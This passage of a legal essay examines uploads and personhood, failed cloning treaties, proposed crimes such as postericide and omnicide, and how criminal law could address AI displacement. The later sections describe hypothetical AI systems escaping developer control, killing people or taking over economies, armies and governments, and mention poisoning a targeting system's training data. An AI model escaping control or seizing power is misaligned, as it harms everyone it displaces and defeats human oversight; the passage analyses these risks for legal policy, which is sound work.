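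Now suppose the scan destroys her brain. She is dead under the usual legal definition, so her marriage ends and her property passes to her heirs. The upload could argue, as the woman with electronic neurons could, that the functions of its brain never ceased but only moved to a computer. But the teacher's body has died, and the law on death concerns the functions of that body. The company's staff could also face a homicide charge if she was alive when they began, since a victim's consent is not normally a defence to killing.

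Some philosophers would say the teacher has survived, because they think a person continues to exist as long as her memory and character continue. If they are right, the law would be treating a living person as dead and giving away her property. But the company could start a second copy with the same memories. Both copies would have an equally good claim to be the teacher, and they could not both be the sole owner of her house. A legislature that wanted to protect uploads would avoid this problem by recognising each one as a new person and distributing the teacher's property under her will.

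Several US states have instead ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 stating that artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota excluded artificial intelligence from its general definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah prohibited government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence, animals, plants, land or bodies of water. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would also declare AI systems non-sentient.

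An upload could argue that these laws do not apply to it because it is a copy of a natural mind, not an artificial one. That is a reasonable reading of "artificial", but the argument would probably fail in Idaho, where a judge could find that a computer is an inanimate object. Evidence that the upload could think or suffer would not help, because personhood under these laws depends on neither.

The state laws do not bind Congress or other states, and a later legislature can repeal them. They also leave the living teacher's rights untouched, so before she died she could set up a company to own the computer and pay for its electricity. The company would be a legal person, but its human directors would control it, and the upload would depend on their goodwill.

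### A species test or a capacities test?

The main advantage of a species test is that nobody, including a newborn or a person in a coma, has to earn human rights. An official can usually apply the test with a birth certificate, which leaves a hostile government little room to declare that some group does not qualify. It would be foolish to give up this protection to accommodate beings that do not yet exist.

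The drawback is that the test would exclude an upload or a chimera even if it could suffer and plan its life as a human does. Supporters could reply that lawmakers can deal with such beings once they exist. That may be too late for the first ones, since their makers would own them and have a financial interest in denying that they could suffer.

A capacities test would instead give rights to any being that could, for example, feel, reason or direct its own life. Its advantage is that these capacities give people a reason to care how someone is treated. Under this test, the woman with electronic neurons and the upload would have the same status if their minds were the same, whereas present law treats them differently because of their histories.

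A strict test of reasoning would exclude babies and some disabled people. A test of feeling would be hard to apply to software, because a program that had learned from human writing could describe pain convincingly whether or not it felt any. Someone would also have to run the tests, and a government could change the pass mark.

A legislature could avoid the worst problems of both approaches by making human descent sufficient for full rights but not necessary. Everyone born to humans would qualify automatically, and so would a cloned child or one born from an embryo model. No one who qualified this way could lose those rights by failing a test of ability. Other beings could gain protection by showing relevant capacities, and the law could give them the benefit of the doubt about whether they can suffer.

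Those protections need not include every right at once. A rule against torturing an upload would place little burden on other people, even if the upload later turned out to feel nothing. A right to vote could affect them much more, because a company that could run a million copies of an upload could outvote a city.

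## Drafting an international crime against humankind

No treaty open to all states makes it a crime to alter or endanger humankind. Governments came closest between 2001 and 2005, when they tried to create a United Nations treaty banning reproductive cloning. They failed even though no government defended the practice.

### The cloning treaty that failed

In August 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to put a convention against reproductive cloning on its agenda. Isasi and Annas explain in *Arbitrage, Bioethics, and Cloning* (2003) that the two governments preferred the General Assembly to UNESCO partly because the United States had left UNESCO in 1984. The governments planned a short treaty against an act that everyone condemned, followed by talks on other kinds of cloning. Jacques Villemain, who spoke for both delegations, said one sentence would be enough for the ban.

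The talks broke down over research cloning, in which scientists clone an embryo to obtain stem cells without transferring it to a uterus. The United States, Spain and the Philippines wanted one treaty banning both research and reproductive cloning. They argued that banning only reproductive cloning would imply that research cloning was acceptable, and that the narrower ban would not work in practice. The second argument had some force, because once a laboratory has cloned embryos, a clinic can transfer one in a few minutes. Supporters of the narrower ban replied that states could license research and keep laboratories separate from fertility clinics.

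Several governments offered compromises. The Netherlands suggested banning reproductive cloning permanently and research cloning for up to five years. South Korea would have let states opt in or out of the rules on research. In 2003 France and Germany proposed that every party should prohibit reproductive cloning, without reservations, and choose whether to prohibit, suspend or regulate other forms of cloning. This would have secured the ban everyone agreed on. But Costa Rica and the United States led a bloc of more than forty countries that insisted on a total ban. The German government was also in an awkward position, because German law prohibited all cloning and its parliament opposed it.

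In November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, proposed postponing the question for two years. The General Assembly's legal committee agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, and the Assembly later shortened the delay to one year. Governments then gave up on a treaty, and on 8 March 2005 the Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Britain, which licenses research cloning, voted against it. The wording did not settle the dispute, because a government that allows research cloning can argue that the research is compatible with human dignity.

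The Council of Europe had avoided this deadlock in 1998 by leaving embryo research out of its cloning protocol. Anyone drafting a worldwide crime should do the same and define the offence as starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, the step that everyone rejects.

### Three proposals compared

Bergsmo, Buis and Song (2022), in *Protected Interests in International Criminal Law*, argue that international criminal law should give greater recognition to humankind's survival and unity. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed doing this through a treaty against cloned and edited births, a crime called postericide, or a crime called omnicide.

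| | Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species | Postericide | Omnicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Starting a pregnancy with a cloned or intentionally edited embryo | Systematic conduct fit to bring about near extinction | Destroying humanity |
| Mental state | Intention | Intention or recklessness | Intention |
| Must harm occur? | No, an attempt is enough | No | Yes for the full crime, so only attempts and preparations could ever come to trial |
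| Who could be tried? | Mainly doctors and scientists | Leaders of states and companies | Anyone, including a person acting alone |
| Main objection | One birth does not endanger the species | Courts could not tell which conduct qualifies | It would miss people who endanger everyone without meaning to |

Annas and colleagues published a draft treaty in 2002, based on discussions at a Boston University conference the year before. Parties would have to take all reasonable measures, including criminal laws, to stop anyone from starting or trying to start a pregnancy with a cloned or intentionally edited embryo. The ban also covers any "other form of gestation", so a scientist could not avoid it by using an animal or an artificial womb. Each state would set up a system to hold fertility clinics and embryo laboratories to standards of consent, safety and ethics. A conference of the parties would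 supervise the treaty, and a monitoring body would publicly denounce violators.

The authors also wanted the treaty and national laws to establish two international crimes: starting a pregnancy to create a clone, and starting one with a genetically altered embryo. They hoped the International Criminal Court (ICC) would eventually try both. In a footnote, they accepted that this might not happen soon and said that establishing the crimes was more important than widening the court's definition of crimes against humanity.

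This is the easiest of the three proposals for a court to apply, because a judge can determine whether someone transferred an edited embryo. The draft also puts a possible moratorium on research cloning in an optional annex, which could have avoided the dispute that ended the UN talks. But it does not define "genetic modification", so it is unclear whether a doctor who replaces faulty mitochondria commits the crime.

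The no-reservations clause would stop a state from joining the treaty and then exempting its own clinics. But a government that wanted to allow the correction of one fatal disease would have to stay out altogether, and its clinics could then legally clone people too. The preamble's warning of genocide or slavery also doesn't fit the crimes very well, since it is a much stronger argument against a large programme than against a single birth.

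The political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed the crime of **postericide** for conduct that endangers everyone, regardless of its effect on the genome. *Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon 2017) defines it as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". In her account, humanity is near extinction when a process is under way that could quickly kill most or all people if it continued. She calls such a process an extinction mechanism, and the crime consists of creating one or making one worse.

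In one of her examples, a fossil fuel company pays for research into spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere and later uses the method to cool the planet, while governments continue to burn fossil fuels. Within fifty years the company collapses, the spraying stops and temperatures rise to seven degrees or more above earlier levels. She does not say who would be guilty. A trial could be hard because some of the people who made the important decisions might have died long before the disaster.

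McKinnon bases the crime on human security rather than on the value of the species. Human security means safety from threats such as violence, hunger and disease, together with confidence that this safety will last. Near-extinction would destroy it for people alive at the time and for those born later. McKinnon also considers the arguments that extinction would be ugly, would end the growth of knowledge or would make present projects pointless, but concludes that international criminal law is unlikely to protect such things.

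This is a better foundation for a crime than the integrity of the species, because it identifies people whom the offender wrongs. It also deals with the case where humanity freely decides to have no more children. McKinnon does not want to accuse childless people of violating everyone's right to security, so she suggests treating security as a public good that nobody has an individual duty to supply by having children.

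McKinnon has to depart from Larry May's theory of crimes against humanity, which requires attackers to choose their victims for belonging to a group smaller than humanity. A disaster that threatens everyone does not meet that condition, so she drops it. She seems right, because it would be strange if endangering everybody made an act less suitable for an international court.

Postericide can be complete without anyone having suffered harm. McKinnon compares it to drunk driving, for which a court can convict someone who got home without an accident. She says international law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment, though it already punishes people who directly and publicly incite genocide even if no genocide follows. Criminalizing recklessness would also be a departure, since international crimes normally require intention. In her account, a reckless person knows that the danger is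 impermissible and creates it anyway.

The comparison with drunk driving also shows the proposal's main weakness. Legislators can set an alcohol limit because they have statistics from many thousands of crashes. No such statistics exist for human extinction, so they cannot set a similar limit for postericide, and judges applying "fit to bring about" would have to choose between competing experts. McKinnon partly answers this by requiring a mechanism that scientists understand well and conditions in which the danger is building up. That helps with climate change, but it would exclude many newer technological dangers, for which she says there is far less evidence.

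She raises two practical objections herself. An ambitious new crime might weaken international criminal law, which is already fragile. It might also lead powerful people to hide what they are doing, which could increase the danger. Secrecy is a serious concern because safety often depends on engineers and managers reporting problems early. Legislators could reduce this risk by protecting anyone who reports a danger in time to prevent it.

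Supporters of criminalizing omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, want a separate convention against it. They think the convention is urgent because technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses may soon let a small group, or even one person, attempt omnicide.

They also argue that omnicide is distinct from genocide and crimes against humanity, and the definitions support this. Genocide requires an intention to destroy a particular group, whereas someone who wants to kill everybody does not care which group the victims belong to. A crime against humanity requires a state or organisational policy, and a lone scientist with a virus has none.

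A new international crime of omnicide would fill a real but narrow gap. National law already punishes attempted mass murder, so the new crime would matter mainly when the suspect's own country could not or would not prosecute. Omnicide also requires an intention to kill everyone, which very few people have ever had. A government that risks a nuclear war usually wants to deter its enemies and survive, so it would not commit omnicide even if the war killed everyone.

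### Wording a risk: the example of ecocide

Campaigners for an international crime of ecocide have also had to draft an offence based on risk. In June 2021 a panel of lawyers defined ecocide as "unlawful or wanton acts" that a person commits knowing there is a "substantial likelihood" that they will cause severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment. According to the Promise Institute's *The Crime of Ecocide*, damage is "long-term" if it is irreversible or if nature cannot repair it within a reasonable time.

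A prosecutor could bring a case before any damage occurred, because knowing that damage is likely is enough. An act is "wanton" if the person recklessly disregards damage that would be clearly excessive in relation to the expected social and economic benefits. This lets a court convict someone who broke no environmental law, but judges must then weigh damage to a forest or a river against jobs and income. The ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question* identifies a clear gravity threshold and a clear rule on intent as the main things such a definition needs to satisfy the legality principle.

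The knowledge requirement would suit a crime against humankind, since internal warnings and risk assessments can prove what a person knew. But the "substantial likelihood" threshold would be too high. Suppose a scientist believes that an experiment has a one in a hundred chance of killing everyone. Almost nobody would want her to go ahead, even though few would call that outcome substantially likely. The probability required should fall as the possible harm grows, so a drafter should require knowledge of "a real danger" and explain that this can include a small chance of an enormous loss.

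The test that weighs harm against expected benefits also needs changing. Some damage to a river can reasonably be weighed against the value of a dam, but a person who risks everyone's life can almost always promise benefits large enough to match the risk, such as an end to disease. Unless the law excluded such promises as a defence, the trial would become an argument about how good the future might have been.

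Belgium added ecocide to its penal code in 2024. In September of that year, Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed making it the fifth crime in the Rome Statute, alongside genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, but the statute's member states have not adopted it.

### Routes to a new crime

States can create an international crime by agreeing on a new convention. Each party would make the act an offence in its own law and either prosecute suspects or extradite them. Willing states can begin without waiting for the others, but the convention would not bind states that stay out or give the International Criminal Court power to hear cases.

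An amendment to the Rome Statute would give the ICC that power. Any party to the statute may propose one, and if the parties cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of them must vote for it. Even then, the court cannot try the new crime if it happens on the territory of a party that has not accepted the amendment, or if that party's nationals commit it. The United States, China, Russia and India have not joined the statute, and they have many of the laboratories and companies that a crime against humankind would be meant to restrain.

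Mackintosh (2021), in *The ICC Should Recognize Ecocide as an International Crime*, writes that states last introduced a new international crime after the Second World War, though that depends on what counts as new. A 1973 convention declared apartheid a crime against humanity, and states included it in the Rome Statute 25 years later. Annas and colleagues accepted roughly this order, with a convention first and the Rome Statute later, for cloning and editing. It is the most realistic order for any crime on which the largest powers disagree.

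A prosecutor could not avoid these two procedures by charging the birth of a healthy clone under "other inhumane acts" in the existing definition of crimes against humanity. That phrase does not cover such a birth, for the reasons given earlier, and under the Rome Statute judges must interpret crimes strictly and may not extend them by analogy. If a government spread a deadly virus among civilians, the prosecutor could charge murder or extermination and would not need the phrase.

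### The treaty talks that began in 2026

Governments are writing a treaty on crimes against humanity, which gives anyone who wants legal protection for the human species an unusual chance to propose it. According to Wetzel's *In Ergänzung zu Rom* (2026), academics and other experts began the project in 2008. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, took it up in 2014 and produced a draft of fifteen articles in 2019. After five years of deadlock, the General Assembly agreed in December 2024 to negotiate a treaty. A preparatory committee met from 19 to 30 January 2026 and will meet again in April 2027, and the treaty conference is due to finish in 2029.

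The commission kept the Rome Statute's list of crimes almost unchanged. Sadat (2026), in *Introduction to the Work of the ABILA Study Group*, reads this as an implicit rejection of new crimes, but adds that the commission never considered proposals for them on their merits. Governments have since proposed many new crimes. Raman (2026), in *Widening the Crime, Narrowing the Machinery*, surveyed the 64 documents that states and other entities submitted by the 30 April deadline. Five would add forced marriage, and others would add the slave trade, starvation, gender apartheid or reproductive violence. China and Brazil would cut back the provision on "other inhumane acts", which would make it even harder to apply to cloning or gene editing.

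Raman's survey mentions no proposal to protect the human species, to punish cloning or gene editing, or to criminalise the endangerment of humanity. The nearest idea in the wider debate is to add severe environmental harm to the proposed treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Critical Juncture for Proposed Crimes Against Humanity Treaty* (2026) reported that some states were interested, and ABILA, the American branch of the International Law Association, published a proposal to do this.

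ABILA also wants the preamble to include a Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who introduced one in 1899. It would declare that people remain protected by "the laws of humanity" and the public conscience in cases no treaty covers. The clause could help a court interpret an unclear rule, but it protects "the human person" rather than the species, and nobody could go to prison for breaking it.

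Ms. Magazine's *Serious Work Begins to Create a Treaty on Crimes Against Humanity* (2026) criticizes the talks for often focusing on crimes and losing sight of the treaty's purpose, "to protect all of humankind". The article is about survivors and affected communities, so it uses "humankind" to mean all people and does not treat their genome or their continued existence as a species as a separate interest. The submissions in Raman's survey also concern harm to people.

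A government could still raise the subject, since states may propose amendments at any time during the negotiations. But adding cloning or reckless endangerment to the list of acts would achieve little, because prosecutors would still have to prove an attack on civilians. A crime against humankind would need its own article without that condition, and many governments would reasonably reply that it belonged in a different treaty.

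Supervision of governments would be harder to obtain than a new definition. The planned treaty has no court, so adding a crime would mostly give national prosecutors more power. Raman found only two detailed designs for a monitoring body, one from Portugal and one from the five Nordic countries, who want a committee of eighteen independent experts. International Law Blog (2026) stresses that states should also prevent these crimes collectively. Only prevention would matter for extinction, because no court would be left to try anyone afterwards.

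### A laboratory with a dangerous virus

Suppose the director of a drug company orders her scientists to make a flu virus that spreads easily and kills most of the people it infects, so that the company can test a vaccine. The laboratory's air filters are faulty. Her safety officer warns her in writing that an escape could kill a large part of humanity, but she continues. Government inspectors discover the virus before it escapes.

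She has not committed a crime against humanity, because she has attacked nobody. The convention on cloned and edited births does not apply, because no one started a pregnancy. She is not guilty of omnicide either, because she wants people alive so that she can sell them vaccines. The ecocide formula would probably not apply even if it covered harm to humans, because an escape was possible but not substantially likely.

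Postericide fits best. The written warning is good evidence of recklessness, and a company's research programme is systematic. But the prosecutor would have to prove that the virus was fit to bring about near extinction. The defence would call experts to say that no epidemic has come close to killing everyone and that isolated communities would survive, so the court might acquit her despite her appalling conduct.

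Suppose a technician steals a sample and plans to release it at an airport because he wants the human race to end. The offence of omnicide was designed for this case, and he would be guilty of attempting or preparing it. He would also be guilty of serious crimes in almost any country, so the new offence would matter only if he fled to a country that refused to try or extradite him.

A drafter could deal with the director more easily by making it a crime to create or keep a listed type of virus without a licence, with a much heavier sentence for anyone who knew of a real danger to a large population. The prosecutor could then rely on the list, the lack of a licence and the safety officer's letter, without having to prove anything about extinction. Experts would have to update the list as the science changed, and publish each addition before anyone could be punished under it.

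Such a law would still depend on inspectors who could enter a laboratory before an accident. If a government valued the company running the laboratory too highly to send inspectors, only an international body with a right of entry could inspect it. The committee that the Nordic countries proposed in 2026 would mainly examine governments' reports and make confidential inquiries, and few other governments have asked for even that much.

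## Applying these laws to AI displacement and posthuman succession

Postericide and omnicide are proposed crimes, not yet law. If an AI company endangered everyone tomorrow, a prosecutor would have to rely on existing crimes, whose drafters had clinics, laboratories and armies in mind. The legality principle limits how broadly she could interpret them, because it lets a court punish only acts that were clearly crimes when the accused committed them.

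### Strict interpretation and the ban on analogy

Under Article 111-3 of the French Penal Code (Legifrance), nobody may be punished for a serious crime unless legislation defines its elements. Article 111-4 requires judges to interpret criminal law strictly.

Article 22 of the Rome Statute, reproduced in the University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law*, requires strict interpretation, forbids analogy, and makes ICC judges resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused.

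Strict interpretation still lets judges work out what the words in an offence's definition mean. A French judge could decide whether "child" in the cloning offence includes a baby who dies during birth. But she could not find someone who built a rogue AI guilty of that offence by reasoning that parliament punished cloning to protect humanity and that a rogue AI threatens humanity far more. That would be an analogy, and she would have to reject it however sensible it seemed.

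Schabas, in *Strict Construction and the Rome Statute*, finds that international judges have rarely cited this rule and "even more rarely applied" it. A prosecutor therefore has some hope of winning with a broad reading when the words of a crime nearly fit the facts, but no plausible reading of "genetically identical" covers a computer program.

The principle matters even when everyone's life is at stake. Without it, a government could imprison anyone it considered a danger to humanity, which would itself be dangerous, and engineers would have no way of knowing which experiments to avoid.

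Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention and UNESCO's declaration create no crimes, so a court can interpret them more broadly than criminal laws, in light of their purpose. But neither text contains a rule about machines for a court to interpret.

### Five ways humans could lose their place

The answers differ so much from one possible future to another that it helps to separate five of them:

- Mass killing: an AI system that its developers can no longer control kills most people, for example by releasing engineered viruses.
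- Loss of control: nobody dies and most people live comfortably, but AI systems run the economy, the armies and the governments, and no human can overrule them.
- Childless succession: people freely stop having children, and AI systems go on running the world after the last human dies.
- Edited descendants: parents edit their embryos, generation after generation, until no unmodified humans remain and biologists would call their descendants a new species.
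- Uploading: people choose brain scans that destroy their bodies, until only computer emulations of them are left.

Mass killing and loss of control are forms of AI displacement, and the other three are forms of posthuman succession. These forms could overlap, since AI systems that had taken control might later start killing people.

The table gives the answer for each scenario under the existing texts and under postericide as McKinnon proposed it.

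| Scenario | French species crimes | Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention | UNESCO declaration | Crimes against humanity | Postericide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass killing | No | No | No | Only if a person used the AI to attack civilians | Yes, if a person acted intentionally or recklessly |
| Loss of control | No, unless people use AI to organise eugenic selection | No | No | Only if people commit listed acts, such as unlawful imprisonment | Probably not |
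| Childless succession | No | No | No | No, unless someone prevents births by force | Probably not |
| Edited descendants | Not for editing alone | Yes, in states that have ratified it | No clear ban | No, if the parents consent | No, unless the edits endanger survival |
| Uploading | No | No | No | No, if people consent | Unclear |

### What the genetic texts cover

The genetic texts cover only the edited descendants, and do so unevenly. Article 13 applies directly, but UNESCO's declaration is unclear on the question. France prohibits the editing in its Civil Code but doesn't list it as a crime against the human species, so French doctors could edit every embryo in the country, and eventually replace *Homo sapiens* there, without committing such a crime.

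The other four scenarios don't require anyone to change inherited DNA. An AI system could kill everyone without modifying any genome. If it kept a copy of the human reference sequence, the information that UNESCO's declaration treats as humanity's heritage would survive human extinction.

The French crime of eugenics applies to people who hand power to AI systems only if they organise the selection of persons. Officials who let an AI system choose which embryos every clinic implants, in order to produce a calmer population, would be organising such a selection, and a court could well convict them. They would commit no crime against the human species if they gave the same system control of the army, the courts and the economy but left reproduction alone.

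The cloning offence does not cover uploading, although both cloning and uploading produce a copy of somebody. It applies only to someone who aims to bring about the birth of a genetically identical child, and a company that makes uploads has no such aim. Convicting the company because uploading resembles cloning would violate the ban on extending criminal offences by analogy.

### Killing is already a crime

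Existing law works much better when a person uses AI to kill. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, imagines a cyberwarfare specialist who corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals for military targets. The specialist wants civilians to die, so Coco would treat him as the direct perpetrator of a war crime. Similarly, a dictator who ordered an AI system to exterminate a population would be guilty of a crime against humanity.

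The Rome Statute's definition of genocide does not cover a succession in which people freely choose not to have children. The definition includes imposing measures "intended to prevent births within the group", but no one has imposed a measure on these people, and humanity as a whole is not one of the listed groups. If a government sterilised people by force, prosecutors could charge a crime against humanity, and also genocide if the government intended to destroy a listed group.

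### What postericide would add

Postericide would cover mass killing even if nobody wanted it, provided that someone had recklessly created the danger. It is harder to apply to loss of control. McKinnon considers a future in which a benign AI manages an artificial environment for a very small human population and keeps it reproducing reliably. She does not count this as near extinction, because no process is under way that would lead to human extinction. Humans could therefore be dependent on machines and well cared for by them without anyone having committed postericide.

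McKinnon accepts that a tyrannical world government could damage people's security as widely as near extinction would, but she treats near extinction as a separate case. A prosecutor could still argue that loss of control over AI leads to extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues find this plausible in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), because AI systems might kill people to stop them from building powerful rivals, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that do not include human survival. If a court accepted that prediction, loss of control would count as part of a process leading to extinction.

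McKinnon considers a case relevant to childless succession, in which the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, a real group, persuades most people to stop having children. She argues that they would probably not be guilty of postericide, because nobody has a duty to have children to keep humanity secure. She is right, because a law imposing that duty would threaten the people it was meant to protect.

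A company that sells AI companions might be in a different position if it knew from its own research that most users lose interest in having families. McKinnon does not blame people going about their daily lives for global dangers, but she thinks some agents have enough influence to act wrongly where ordinary people do not. The company might have that much influence. The prosecutor would still have to explain why the danger was impermissible when every customer had chosen the product, and would probably fail without evidence of deception.

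Whether uploading counts as postericide depends on whether a court follows the wording of the crime's definition or its purpose. Destructive scanning would quickly reduce the number of living humans, which fits McKinnon's description of an extinction mechanism. But she bases the crime on human security, and volunteers who expect to survive as uploads may feel secure. A court could reasonably acquit the company if everyone had a real choice. The company's defense would be much weaker if people agreed only because those who kept their bodies could no longer earn a living.

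### Why a trial would fail or come too late

No court can try the AI system itself. Article 25 of the Rome Statute limits the ICC's jurisdiction to natural persons, so the ICC cannot try the company either. French courts can convict companies, but not software. Coco reports that a minority of scholars would consider punishing AI for "hard AI crimes", their term for harm that nobody can trace to a person's wrongful act. Most scholars disagree, because criminal law presupposes someone who can form an intention and for whom punishment means something. In the scenarios that matter most here, a court could also hardly impose a sentence, because no human could control the system.

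Making AI systems obey the criminal law is also hard. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that most offences require a "guilty mind", a concept that lawyers developed for humans and that engineers cannot easily turn into a rule for an AI agent.

A court can examine the intent of the people who build AI systems, but they seldom intend a disaster. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person intends a result if she means to cause it or knows that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A developer who believes that her system has a one in ten chance of killing millions meets neither condition. She is reckless, and the ICC does not normally convict people for recklessness. Coco notes that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the war crime of attacking civilians. That precedent could support prosecuting a general who deploys an unreliable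 weapon, but not a company that has attacked nobody.

Article 28 does not solve this problem. It lets the ICC convict a military commander who should have known that his forces were committing crimes, and a prosecutor might compare a developer to the commander and her AI system to his troops. But this argument, too, is an analogy, because the article applies to crimes that forces or subordinates commit, and software cannot legally commit a crime.

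Causation is another obstacle. One company might train a system, another might connect it to laboratory equipment, and a government might then remove a restriction, after which the system does something none of them foresaw. Coco discusses this as the "problem of many hands", which grows worse because training data from many sources also shapes what a system does. Engineers often cannot explain why a system acted as it did, so a prosecutor would have trouble proving what any of those involved should have expected.

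The most basic difficulty is that prosecution could come too late. After a mass killing there might be no judges, and after a loss of control the courts could enforce only the judgments that the AI systems allowed. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, accept that prosecution may be irrelevant once an AI has ended humanity. They add that states would have to investigate and prosecute those responsible for smaller AI attacks. Such trials could deter other developers, but a smaller attack may not happen before a catastrophic one.

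### An offence of endangerment

A criminal law against AI displacement therefore has to apply before the disaster. Suppose a safety team warns the head of its AI company in writing that a new system has a one in ten chance of escaping control and killing many people. She releases it anyway, and inspectors shut it down a week later, before it hurts anyone.

She has committed no species crime and no crime against humanity. France has a general offence of endangering others, but it requires an immediate risk of death or serious injury and a deliberate breach of a specific safety rule. Unless such a rule exists for AI, she has probably not committed that offence either.

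If the system killed ten thousand people before engineers stopped it, a French prosecutor could charge her with causing death through carelessness. The basic maximum prison sentence for that offence is one tenth of the maximum for a doctor who produces one healthy clone.

She would have the state of mind that postericide requires, since she knew of the danger and ignored it. The prosecutor would still have to prove that releasing the system was fit to bring about near extinction. McKinnon lists AI among the technologies whose dangers scientists understand less well than those of climate change or nuclear war, and does not claim that any actual conduct already meets her test.

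Expert opinion would help the prosecutor, but perhaps not enough. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. This is a good reason for governments to act, but in a criminal trial the defence would reply that most respondents thought the risk was lower and that a survey cannot show how this particular system would have killed everyone.

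An offence based on a licence would avoid that argument. Scher and colleagues propose limits that an inspector can measure:

- No one may train an AI system with more than 10^24 computing operations.
- Training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval and monitoring.
- No one may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful type of AI chip, outside a monitored facility.

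A court could convict someone who broke these rules without deciding whether humanity had been close to extinction. The limits on computing are crude because better algorithms let developers build more capable systems with the same amount of it, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. For a criminal lawyer, this restriction is the weakest part of the plan, because a researcher can count operations but may not know whether a new idea about training "advances toward" superintelligence. The law would have to list the forbidden subjects before it punished anyone.

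Strict liability, which makes a person liable without proof of intention or recklessness, would also make convictions easier. Coco describes the legal scholar Christine Carpenter's suggestion that it could apply to "ultrahazardous" AI attacks, whose danger reasonable care cannot remove. Strict liability could justify fining a company or withdrawing its licence, but it is a poor basis for a long prison sentence because an engineer who had taken every available precaution could still be imprisoned.

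### Are the genetic laws a precedent?

A campaigner could accept that the genetic texts do not apply to AI and still cite them as precedents. They show that states will protect humankind before any harm occurs, even when everyone directly involved has consented. France's cloning offence, for example, requires neither an unwilling patient nor a birth. If an AI company argued that its customers are happy and that nothing has gone wrong yet, it would be repeating arguments that legislators have already rejected for cloning.

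Human cloning also seems to show that a prohibition can last, since decades after Dolly the sheep, nobody has proved that a cloned child exists. But cloning was easy to give up because few people wanted it and no rich companies were competing to sell it, whereas several are competing to build superintelligence. Many people also opposed cloning for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as its link with destroying embryos for research. The cloning talks at the United Nations are a less encouraging precedent, because governments that agreed on the central ban still failed to write a treaty.

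The genetic laws are much less useful as models for what to prohibit. They protect human descent and, on the best reading, equality, but AI displacement threatens human control and survival. A law modelled on Article 13 would prohibit parents from giving their child heritable resistance to disease, which many people would welcome, but would not prohibit AI systems from ruling over genetically unmodified humans.

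The precedent on consent could also give states too much power. If a state may override people's choices simply to preserve the species, it might forbid a dying woman from uploading her mind even if she has no other hope of survival, or pressure couples to have children. A law on dangerous AI does not need such broad power, because most of the people it protects never agreed to the risk.

A better precedent is the principle that nobody has the right to impose a risk on everyone else. It underlies the treaty that Annas and his colleagues proposed, and Bostrom largely accepts it for superintelligence. The principle would apply to the head of the AI company, who risked people's lives without their consent, but not to the couple who corrected a disease gene in their daughter, unless someone could show that their choice endangered other people.

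### What lawyers writing about AI rely on

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Under the precautionary principle, states should not wait for scientific certainty before taking cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.
2. The principle began in environmental law, but states and courts have since applied it to public health and to dangerous technologies.
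3. The right to life requires states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, including threats that are uncertain or that no human directs.
4. Many experts regard advanced AI as such a threat.
5. States must therefore assess the danger, regulate and supervise developers, and deter reckless ones.

The second step is open to dispute. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. Druzin and colleagues cite this finding but consider support for the principle strong enough. They also quote a diplomat who said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" when refusing, on behalf of small island states, to wait for conclusive evidence in the 1991 climate negotiations.

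The third step has better support. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the right to life to natural disasters and to dangerous activities such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. The UN Human Rights Committee has considered threats from rising seas that were ten to fifteen years away. A laboratory that trains dangerous AI is fairly similar to a badly run reservoir in this respect, so a duty to assess and supervise it follows fairly easily. A duty to ban superintelligence would be much harder to derive, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open.

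Critics object that regulating AI would sacrifice assured benefits to prevent a speculative harm. Druzin and colleagues reply that the precautionary principle asks for cost-effective measures and does not require the benefits of AI to be weighed against the risk of extinction. They add that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the principle, accepts precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. This answers the objection that precaution is irrational, but a government still has to decide how much useful AI to give up.

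The right to life has a practical advantage over the genetic texts because courts and committees already hear complaints about it. But it binds states, not companies, and it protects only life. It therefore applies well to mass killing, but it offers much less against a loss of human control in which everyone stays safe, and it gives no clear reason to stop people from freely choosing to have no children.

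Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, come closer to protecting the species as such. They mainly argue that even if some future AI systems had legal rights, states could still require an off-switch that suspends a system without erasing it, much as the law allows quarantine. They begin from the human right to protection and conclude that states must protect people from AI "as individuals, as members of communities, and as a species". They rely on the right to life and the prohibition of genocide. The right to life supports protecting every individual, which in practice would protect the species from extermination. The prohibition of genocide adds less than they suggest, because humanity is not one of the groups it protects.

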